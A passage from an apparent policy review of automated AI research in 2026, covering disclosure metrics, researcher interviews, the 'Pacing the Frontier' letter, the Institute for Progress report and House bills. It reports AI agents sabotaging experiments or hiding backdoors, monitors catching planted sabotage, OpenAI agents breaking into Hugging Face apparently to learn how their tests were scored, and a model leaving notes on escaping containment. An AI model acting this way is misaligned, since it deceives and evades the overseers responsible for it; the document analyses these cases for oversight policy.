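| Agents' share of computing costs | 25% | 63% | 13% | 25% |

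Capital share rises to 89 percent in every case, although the company uses more agents in only one. An official could distinguish the cases by asking how the company divides its computing power, but Chan and colleagues rate that information as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and research productivity. Companies would disclose capital share more readily, but it is hard to interpret without this information.

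Capital share also becomes harder to interpret as it approaches 100 percent. A rise of only five points, from 90 to 95 percent, means that computing costs have gone from 9 to 19 times all other costs. A company that wanted to appear less automated could also book some of its research computing as a cost of serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

### Researchers' time

A company would track how researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies the activity on their screens. The software would distinguish tasks such as writing code and designing experiments from those such as directing AI tools and reviewing their output. A large shift towards directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. The same data would also show how much time people spend checking the AI tools' work.

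However, hours are a poor measure of care. A researcher can leave an agent's report open for an hour while thinking about something else, and the software doesn't record thinking she does away from her computer. Review time also means little without the volume of work under review. If review time doubles while agents produce ten times as much work, each piece gets a fifth as much time as before. A change in the company's priorities could also alter the figures, even if AI did no more of the work than before.

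Chan and colleagues rate this metric as low to moderate in sensitivity. Broad averages reveal little, but a detailed breakdown could show competitors what a company is working on and where it is struggling. Employees may have a stronger objection than companies, since the software would monitor them all day.

### Safety and capability research

A company can compare several metrics for safety and capability research to find out whether safety research is keeping pace. It might ask safety and capability teams how much AI tools speed up their work, or test models on tasks typical of each field. Chan and colleagues worry that AI will speed up safety research less because safety results are harder to measure. For example, if a model hides its misbehaviour, a safety technique that has failed may appear to have worked.

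Staff surveys are the easiest way to make the comparison, but they rely on people's impressions. People may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI does all of it, so their answers can leave out the largest gains. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has disclosed a mean productivity gain of four times among staff using Mythos Preview. Even if that figure is accurate, the company's research won't go four times as fast if everyone is waiting for the same chips.

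Tests are more objective, but most cover software engineering, and few cover safety work such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The company would also decide which work counts as safety research. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably makes them safer and easier to sell, so a company could choose whether to count it as safety research based on which looked better.

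Survey answers and test scores are not very sensitive, and Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish good results voluntarily. Weak results are more likely to stay private. Chan and colleagues also point out that good results could lead a company to take more risks because it believes its safety research is keeping up.

### Subversion incidents

In a subversion incident, an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. The company would record what the system did, which task it was working on, how staff noticed and how much damage it did or could have done. The company would also judge whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. More frequent or more serious incidents would suggest that the work needs closer oversight, even if the company stopped every attempt.

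The number of reported incidents depends heavily on how well the company looks for them. Suppose it plants fake sabotage attempts to test its monitors, which catch half of them. If the monitors also find 20 real incidents, the true number may be around 40. A year later, better monitors catch 80 percent of the planted attempts and find 24 real incidents, which suggests a true number of about 30. Reported incidents have risen by a fifth even though the estimated total has fallen by a quarter.

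These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, though a capable model's attempts might be much subtler. Still, an official who receives a count of incidents should also ask how the monitors performed on planted attempts, a metric that the GovAI recommendations do not assign to anyone. Without it, a company could report fewer incidents by monitoring less. It could also classify awkward cases as misunderstandings, and the model's written reasoning might not show whether that classification is correct, because the reasoning can be misleading.

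Chan and colleagues rate incident data as moderately to highly sensitive. Publishing it could reveal specific vulnerabilities and reduce confidence in a company's products, so they suggest that governments set up a way to receive it confidentially.

### What the metrics could miss

Many of the 14 metrics record automation only after it has happened. Progress could also accelerate dramatically while the metrics barely changed if AI took over the last task holding research back, such as setting its direction.

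Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and they might understate how much they had automated for fear that the government would intervene. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run some measurements, such as staff surveys, to a common standard.

The companies also need these measurements to apply their own rules. When the paper came out, Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for AI that compressed two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. OpenAI's policy had a threshold for models that helped as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how the researchers worked in 2024. Neither company can tell whether it has crossed its threshold without measuring how much AI is contributing.

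### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously done so. The rest were nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

The researchers found seven participants through papers on topics like recursive self-improvement and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. People already interested in the subject were therefore more likely to take part, although the team also looked for critics.

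Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and drew on 14 questions. Participants said how they expected AI to accelerate AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and whether companies would release the models capable of causing one. They also discussed which safeguards might help or backfire. One question was about red lines, and an optional one was about a treaty against AI systems copying or improving themselves autonomously, an idea close to the 2024 Beijing statement.

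Twenty of the 25 people considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must therefore have been worried about automated research without being convinced that it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

Interviewees' doubts often concerned computing power, which came up as a constraint in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty would be recognising a good idea, since AI can easily produce many ideas.

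Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly and that their leaders encouraged this. One academic said that raising it in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have seen recent progress firsthand, which gives their view some weight. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors.

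### Red lines and transparency

The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if someone crosses it. Participants disagreed about whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties.

A precise red line may not match the danger. A government could forbid models above a certain score on a research benchmark, but a model might exceed that score and be harmless, or be dangerous below it. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but is much harder to apply. One participant noted that even improving a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, could count as self-improvement.

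They also worried about enforcement. One researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Red lines would also be hard to time, because one drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A former frontier researcher called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The main argument for them is that a company can talk its way around a crude rule less easily than around an official's judgement.

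Transparency appealed to people who doubted red lines because it doesn't require agreement on where the danger begins. People who expect gradual progress can support a reporting duty as a modest precaution, while those who fear explosive progress can support it as an early warning. If the danger never appears, requiring reports will also have done less harm than banning useful research. But some objections to red lines also apply to a reporting duty, since a regulator still has to define automated research and check what companies say about it.

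Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured transparency, but in their results section they count only five who clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Both can be true, because a person can want transparency and fixed thresholds. However, none of the 14 interview questions was directly about transparency, so the interviews are weaker evidence of near-unanimity than the abstract suggests.

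The results are harder to reconcile with another figure in the abstract, that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal or government use. The results section counts 20 people with a clear answer, of whom ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. Field alone devised the categories for analysing the interviews, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The study didn't check how far a second person would have agreed with the analysis.

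A sample like this is good for learning what arguments informed people make, such as why some researchers at frontier companies consider red lines unworkable. It doesn't establish what proportion of AI researchers agree with them. The sample wasn't random, and even if it had been, a result of 20 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent.

The interviews also predate the large increase in automation that Anthropic reported in 2026. In August, Field (2026) wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that making models better at programming and AI research was increasingly a top priority at the leading companies.

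The participants' reasons for expecting secrecy help explain why disclosure matters. Twelve mentioned that releasing a research model would help competitors, and ten mentioned scarce computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries, so selling access to customers could be a poor use of the chips. But ten mentioned financial pressure to release models, because companies need revenue and new investment.

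### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues addressed their questions to companies that use their own models for what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, safety testing and generating training data. Apollo Research's 2025 report had defined internal deployment as making a system available only within the company. This would exclude a model that writes most of a company's training code if customers can also buy access to it. Charnock and colleagues include such models, since the dangers of automated research depend mainly on what a model does inside the company.

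They weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure mainly by category, and the table applies their reasoning to each question. They would prioritize the four marked items, which they consider valuable and relatively easy to disclose. "Auditors" here includes independent evaluators such as METR.

| Category | What the company would disclose | Benefit | Risk | Suggested audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
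| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones | Suggests what safety training they had | Reveals plans for a new model | Regulators and auditors first, the public later |
| Capabilities | Scores on a few tests of AI research skills | Shows sudden jumps | Tests are costly to run well | Public |
| Capabilities | Internal models' share of the computing used to run models | Indicates the pace of automation | Reveals strategy and may encourage a race | Broad public summary; details to regulators and auditors |
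| Capabilities | Broad differences from public models (priority) | Reveals dangers that public models don't show | Reveals a lead to competitors | Public summary |
| Use | Tasks the models perform | Identifies high-risk uses | Reveals working methods | Public summary; details to auditors |
| Use | How long they work without human direction | Indicates how large an accident could be | Attracts criticism | Auditors and regulators |
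| Use | Share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews (priority) | Reveals gaps in oversight | Damages the company's reputation | Regulators |
| Safeguards | Safeguards in place (priority) | Provides assurance | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade them | Public summary; details to auditors |
| Safeguards | How the company has stress-tested them | Shows whether they work | Exposes weaknesses | Auditors and regulators |
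| Safeguards | Scores on tests of misalignment and ease of monitoring | Shows whether safeguards match the danger | Damages the company's reputation | Public summary; details to auditors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses | Shows which dangers the company has considered | Lets competitors excuse their own weak rules | Public summary |
| Governance | Staff rules and channels for raising concerns | Confirms that employees can report problems | Reveals missing protections | Public |
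| Governance | Behaviour the company monitors and its planned response (priority) | Shows whether it is prepared | Reveals what monitors look for | Regulators; public summary |
| Governance | How the company reviews its practices | Shows whether rules keep up with models | Reveals details of audits | Public summary; details to auditors |
| Governance | Who has access | Reveals insider risk and concentrated control | Reveals internal structure | Auditors and regulators |

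The priority list is a sensible start on safety, but a government would learn little from it about how far automation had gone. Only the share of changes that experts review bears directly on that. A company could answer all four priority questions without disclosing whether its agents work alone for minutes or for days. None of the 15 questions covers recent incidents, although Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that disclosing them would be useful.

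Companies could answer the questions in the documents they publish with new models, but those documents could miss research that doesn't contribute to a particular product. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report, with a new edition every 90 days or whenever the company's internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. Large developers already send California regular summaries of internal risk, which Charnock and colleagues expect companies to reuse.

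They don't settle what counts as a significant change. One option, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is to require an update when something invalidates the company's published argument that its use of a model is safe. If little has changed, the company can mostly reaffirm that argument in its quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues would also require companies to report new uses for privileged tasks, even if the company believes the old argument still covers them.

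Outsiders would have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later hold their published safety frameworks against them. This seems optimistic, since others can do so only if they discover that a company misled them.

Giving outsiders access has produced better evidence. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May 2026, METR also published an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

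### What should be public

The interviews don't settle who should receive the information. Participants wanted mandatory reporting and more visibility into internal models, but publication or a confidential report to an agency could satisfy either demand. Chan and colleagues decide this for each metric according to its sensitivity. Charnock and colleagues propose a public summary and a detailed confidential version for regulators and auditors.

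For the most sensitive metrics, the GovAI paper suggests that governments might collect company figures and combine them into industry-wide totals or averages. This protects individual companies but can hide the company that matters most. If four companies each use 10 percent of their computing power to run research agents and a fifth uses 60 percent, the average is an unremarkable 20 percent. The government would need to see the separate figures even if it published only the average.

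Until the risks of disclosure are clearer, Charnock and colleagues leave it to companies to decide which information is public and which is confidential. That gives companies a lot of room to withhold answers, many of which could embarrass them. Secrecy is easy to justify when publication would help an attacker or encourage competitors to race, but harder when the only harm is to the company's reputation, since customers and legislators may have good reason to think less of a company that rarely checks its agents' work.

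There is still an argument for keeping some embarrassing findings confidential. A company that expects to publish every fault it finds may stop looking, and staff may speak more openly to an auditor who won't name them publicly. But the public would then depend on regulators to act on what they learned. For example, the public might know that a company monitors all its research agents, while only the regulator would know how often the monitors had missed sabotage planted as a test.

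## Summer 2026: the employees' letter and the Institute for Progress report

In the spring of 2026, policy researchers were asking how well companies supervise the agents they use internally. In July the public learned of a case in which supervision had failed. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored their tests.

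Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar and found three cases, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute also cites an account of an OpenAI model that, during cybersecurity tests, left notes telling future models how to escape the company's containment. The location and contents of the notes were still unclear. If the account is accurate, the episode is a small-scale version of what researchers fear from automated research, a model influencing how its successor behaves.

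OpenAI could shut its agents down because they were still running on its servers. In the institute's report, Fist and colleagues worry that a future model might copy its weights to rented servers elsewhere and keep running for weeks or months, with nobody reliably able to stop it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter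 Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) includes the full text.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic had the most, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. Based on staff numbers on LinkedIn, the signatories made up nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

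The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter officially. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the letter, according to Reuters.

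People with very different plans signed the letter. Among the OpenAI employees whom Mowshowitz quotes, Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposed any permanent stop. Jason Wolfe wanted to begin with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, which was closer to what the policy reports proposed.

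The letter shows that many insiders, including some who run the companies, are worried about automated research, but it gives outsiders no new evidence for judging whether the worry is justified.

### How well the letter's claims held up

The Institute for Progress published its report nine days later, on 6 August. Saif Khan, one of its seven authors, had also worked on CSET's workshop report. Fist and colleagues pointed out that the employees had not specifically justified their claims. They examined three: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automating it would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. They found empirical support for the first claim, though with much uncertainty. They thought the other two rested more on qualitative arguments, but they could not rule them out.

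For the engineering side of research, they cite METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every seven months. That is close to the long-run trend in *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 METR post they cite, which gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. METR's March correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20 percent. Later estimates of the doubling time, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, are close to four months.

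The difference affects how long governments have to prepare. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. With a doubling time of seven months, a model that could do the same with tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, would be just under two years away. With a doubling time of four months it would be about 13 months away, and with one of 89 days, about 10 months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it's hard to tell which rate still holds. But by using the slowest rate, Fist and colleagues understated their own case for early preparation.

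The evidence on research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying, is less clear. Fist and colleagues cite an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Two people are a small comparison group, and a problem with a numerical score suits agents that can try many variations. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished papers, where success was harder to score, the reviewers rejected both results.

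It is also unclear whether partial automation has sped up AI progress overall. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A simple METR model forecast that AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for example if chips ran short or each discovery took more work than the last.

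On the second claim, Fist and colleagues share the familiar worries about oversight, time and concentrated power. As precedents for concentrated power, they cite companies that abused an advantage over the public, including tobacco firms that knew more than the public about the harms of smoking and used their money and influence to mislead people. These cases show that companies sometimes exploit secret knowledge, but they aren't evidence that automated research will produce such an advantage.

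### How strong the feedback would have to be

The report draws on work by the Elasticity Institute, a group of nine economists that METR supports financially. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI-driven research would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation. They first presented the paper in July and revised it in September.

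Their basic model has two feedback effects. Past discoveries can make further discoveries easier or harder. Better algorithms also make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The economists express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if:

effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

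Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.4 percent and makes models 0.5 percent more capable. If each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent, research speeds up by a total of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 percent, and growth gradually slows. If models become more useful to researchers and that 0.8 percent gain per 1 percent of capability rises to 1.4 percent, the total is 1.1 percent and growth accelerates. These numbers are invented, but they show why full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion. A company could hand all its research to AI and still have a total below 1 percent because ideas were getting harder to find.

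Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated that real-world progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

The two METR co-authors called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a METR note published on 22 July. One reason for caution is that the threshold depends partly on the ratio of algorithmic progress to growth in research effort. Published estimates of that progress across the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year, and using the higher estimate instead of the lower would nearly double the ratio. If nothing else changed, research would then need only about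 half the productivity gain to accelerate by itself, so the gap between 9 and 15 percent is too small to be reassuring.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty by releasing data they already have. The economists most want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public figures for what companies spend on running models to do research.

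They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can often check the result, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Officials could then overestimate the effect of a company's models on the economy if they saw only its research benchmarks, or miss a dramatic change in the laboratory if they watched only the economy.

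### Pacing as an if-then plan

Fist and colleagues called pacing vague and proposed a conditional version. The government and companies would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff out of the dangerous work. It could use them to spread existing AI more widely, by serving more customers or developing new applications, or to make further automation safer, by improving its models or society's defences.

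Suppose a company has 40,000 chips running agents that design and train its next model, and those agents begin producing big jumps in capability every week. Under an agreed threshold, the company might keep 10,000 chips on that work, use 20,000 to serve customers and give 10,000 to teams that test its monitoring. Its models would keep improving, perhaps much faster than in 2026. Fist and colleagues likewise suggest that pacing could only prevent a jump the size of Mythos from happening every day.

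One difficulty is that a company can use the money it earns from serving customers to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as an economic feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power and data. A company that paced its research by selling more AI could therefore have far more chips for research a year later. This might still be worthwhile if people used the year to improve safety, but the plan would have to cover what happens to the extra revenue.

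Setting the thresholds is the hardest part. The Institute for Progress offers some only as illustrations: an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, one helping someone make an effective biological weapon cheaply, and misalignment incidents that cause a certain amount of harm. These events would be fairly easy to recognise, but the danger would already have arrived by then. The institute also suggests a threshold based on how quickly models improve. This could give earlier warning, but officials would need good data from inside the companies to apply it.

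The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, has begun work on the same problem through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. The institute notes that nobody agrees on which signs should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It plans to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify thresholds, set out how to monitor and escalate problems, and write guidance on managing the risks. Its announcement is undated and does not yet include any thresholds.

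In the meantime, Fist and colleagues recommend what they call low-regret policies, which would be worth having even if the danger never materialised. A policy should meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
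- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

The report has 23 recommendations in seven groups.

| Group | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Voluntary publication of research metrics; legal duties on safety information |
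| Government capacity | 3 | A larger CAISI; clearer roles for agencies; better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines for very rapid growth in capabilities |
| Verification | 6 | Ways to check how companies and countries use their chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
| The US lead | 7 | Export controls, protection against theft and copying, electricity, data centres |
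| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China; joint work among national AI institutes |

### Voluntary metrics and legal duties

The Institute for Progress builds on the CSET and Elasticity Institute lists and divides the information it wants into five categories. It would leave three to voluntary publication and make the other two compulsory.

| Category | Examples | Route |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Performance on long and messy tasks; how much each part of training contributes to progress | Voluntary |
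| Ability to do AI research | Scores for engineering, running experiments and setting strategy | Voluntary |
| Automation inside each company | Size of tasks given to AI; how often people review them; use of computing power; gap between internal and public models | Voluntary |
| Risk management and incidents | Safety frameworks; steps taken to follow them; incidents arising from automated research | Law |
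| Model behaviour specifications | The values and rules a company wants its models to follow | Law |

The first category reflects how little outsiders know about recent training methods. Companies now train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Fist and colleagues consider this method a key driver of progress, but researchers outside the companies don't have a good understanding of how its results change with scale.

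A government would learn most about automation from the third category. It includes the share of experimental computing used for experiments designed by AI rather than people. It also includes the causes of each company's progress, so officials could tell whether its models were improving because of better algorithms, better data or more chips.

Fist and colleagues argue that publication would restore an older norm. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how performance improves with computing power and data. They also think that Chinese and American companies already know most of the general science, so publishing it would barely change their relative positions. They believe the public interest in company figures outweighs commercial sensitivity. They would exempt new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't have.

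They still recommend against requiring companies to publish the metrics. Instead, they would have employees press their managers and work through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. If the public interest does outweigh a company's commercial objections, it seems odd to let the company decide. CSET's worry that a law might lock in the wrong metrics is a reason to revise them often, but it doesn't justify letting companies report nothing.

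Companies' record on voluntary disclosure since then is mixed. METR's researchers credited AI companies with releasing a lot of useful data in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic published its automation index in September, though no law required it. In November, however, Anthropic blacked out much of an outside assessment of its research speed. Voluntary publication seems to work best for figures that a company doesn't mind its competitors seeing, but a threshold based on research speed would depend on figures that companies want to keep from competitors. A legal duty to give those figures to CAISI in confidence would avoid most of the commercial objection, but it isn't among the 23 recommendations.

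The law would require companies to publish how they manage the risks of internal use and to report safety incidents to the government, and it would protect employees who raised concerns. Bills before Congress already contained most of these measures, so Fist and colleagues saw a need for new legislation only on model behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

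A specification becomes more important as agents take over research. If an agent hides a failed experiment, outsiders need to know whether its developer forbade such behaviour, allowed it or never considered it. But the document describes what the company intended, and a model may do something else. If the company trained its internal research agents on different rules, a duty that applied only to public products would not cover those rules.

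### CAISI inside the companies

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for the 184 staff it had proposed earlier. The America First Policy Institute had suggested $50 million to $100 million. Fist and colleagues call the $84 million a minimum and expect a real response to automated research to require much more. For comparison, they cite a RAND estimate of $277 million to $345 million for one large data centre secure enough to protect models from hostile states.

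They consider CAISI's independence and working methods more important than its size. They want it to have direct access to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, so that a warning would not have to go through the Commerce Department first. CAISI would become the government's centre of expertise on frontier AI and would advise other agencies in their areas, for example the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on biological risks.

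The plan's boldest proposal is to place CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could learn about major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. California receives a quarterly summary of internal risk assessments, and the company decides what goes into it. An official on site could notice that engineers had stopped reading agents' results, or that a new internal model had taken over work that people were doing a month earlier. The institute doesn't specify whether a company could refuse to admit these officials or which records they could demand. Without rights to enter and to demand records, the officials would see only what the company chose to show them.

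CAISI would also organise outside evaluators and sign contracts with companies to support safety work, for example by subsidising computing power for alignment teams. The contracts could fund research that companies neglect, but CAISI would then be funding companies it also evaluates. Officials who work beside a company's staff every day, and might later apply for jobs there, could become reluctant to report unfavourable findings. Congress could reduce both risks by separating the contracts from the evaluations and rotating officials between companies.

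CAISI's other main task would be to write guidelines for very rapid growth in capabilities, with advice from companies, outside evaluators and others. The guidelines would cover risk thresholds, how closely people should supervise automated research, and how a company should divide its resources between capability and safety. They would also explain how a company that crossed a threshold could move researchers and chips without ruining itself commercially. Fist and colleagues don't want the government or companies to commit to the guidelines in advance. They think most of the value lies in government and industry planning together before an emergency.

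### Checking on rivals and buying time

Inside the United States, the government could enforce pacing through the courts. An agreement with China is harder, because each side could gain by promising to slow its research and secretly continuing. The Institute for Progress therefore devotes six recommendations to verification. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work in that field.

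Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use, because training a large model tends to produce large, synchronised peaks in power, while serving customers uses less power more evenly. A country could try to disguise one as the other, so inspectors might also rerun a small random sample of the computations to check whether they match what the country reported. An AI inspector could also read secret records, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

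None of these methods is mature. The institute wants a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to fund prototypes. It also proposes a contest in which teams would run small data centres under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat. Without such technology, governments might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Fist and colleagues fear that "pacing" would then mean pausing in practice.

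Stronger defences could also allow models to become more capable before pacing is necessary. If software companies could repair flaws quickly, for instance, a model that was good at finding them would be less dangerous. Fist and colleagues expect Chinese organisations to have widely usable models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which would leave about four months after their report to prepare.

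The largest group of recommendations aims to extend the American lead over China, which the report puts at about eight months. The report argues that the United States can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. The institute believes that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with measures to stop Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones, could in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. It also recommends new electricity supplies and data centres.

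These measures are harder to see as low-regret, because they impose costs on chipmakers and may make China less willing to discuss the joint guidelines that the report also recommends. Fist and colleagues answer that a longer lead would give American negotiators more leverage, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to verify nuclear limits while competing in other areas. But more American chips could also speed up automated research at American companies, unless those companies chose to use the extra time for safety.

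### Objections to pacing

Critics complained that the letter was vague. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that it left the mechanisms for pacing undefined. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, called the wording too soft for a technology that many experts think could destroy civilisation. He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of disaster was 2 to 20 percent or 90 percent.

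The institute's conditional plan partly addresses the first complaint, since it sets out what would happen after a company crossed a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing differently, as controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, a company could have to stop at the limit even if it was moving slowly, whereas under the institute's it could pass the same level as long as its research stayed outside the dangerous categories.

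The low-regret approach makes sense for someone who is unsure whether the danger is real and wants policies useful either way. It doesn't address Soares's argument, because someone who thinks catastrophe is likely would accept large sacrifices to prevent it and would see transparency and prize contests as too little.

The opposite complaint is that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new medicines. Fist and colleagues take this seriously, which is why they would redirect resources instead of leaving them idle. They also argue that if nobody prepared, a frightened public could demand cruder measures than pacing, such as a ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research and also leave less computing power for other uses. Their argument is strongest for the preparatory steps, most of which would not slow AI research. The harm from pacing itself would depend on thresholds that nobody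 has set.

The concern about regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Most of the letter's signatories worked for companies that already led the field, and one of those companies had helped write it. A limit on the most advanced research could protect these companies by making it harder for newcomers to overtake them. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, mentions critics who attributed it to the profit motive or saw it as the start of international tyranny, but he doesn't answer them in detail.

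The institute's criteria rule out a system that concentrates power in a few companies, but its plan relies on those companies for advice on the thresholds, voluntary data on their research and cooperation with embedded officials. The institute also promises to protect their commercial viability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed the letter, welcomed the report in *Import AI 468* (2026) as a way to give governments more options as AI advances. His approval shows that at least one leading figure in the industry finds the proposals acceptable, but not whether they would restrain a company that wanted to go faster.

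## Bills in Congress, June to December 2026

When the Institute for Progress published its report on 6 August 2026, the House of Representatives already had two bills that would make companies tell the federal government about dangers from models they use internally. A third bill, introduced at the end of August, would require figures to be collected on how much AI systems contribute to building new models. Other members of Congress proposed emergency shutdown powers and outright bans.

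### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 25 June. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers are dangerous enough to cover. A covered developer would then have seven days to report certain kinds of behaviour, capability or incident.

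A company would also have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the company knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. None of the state laws has a similar requirement.

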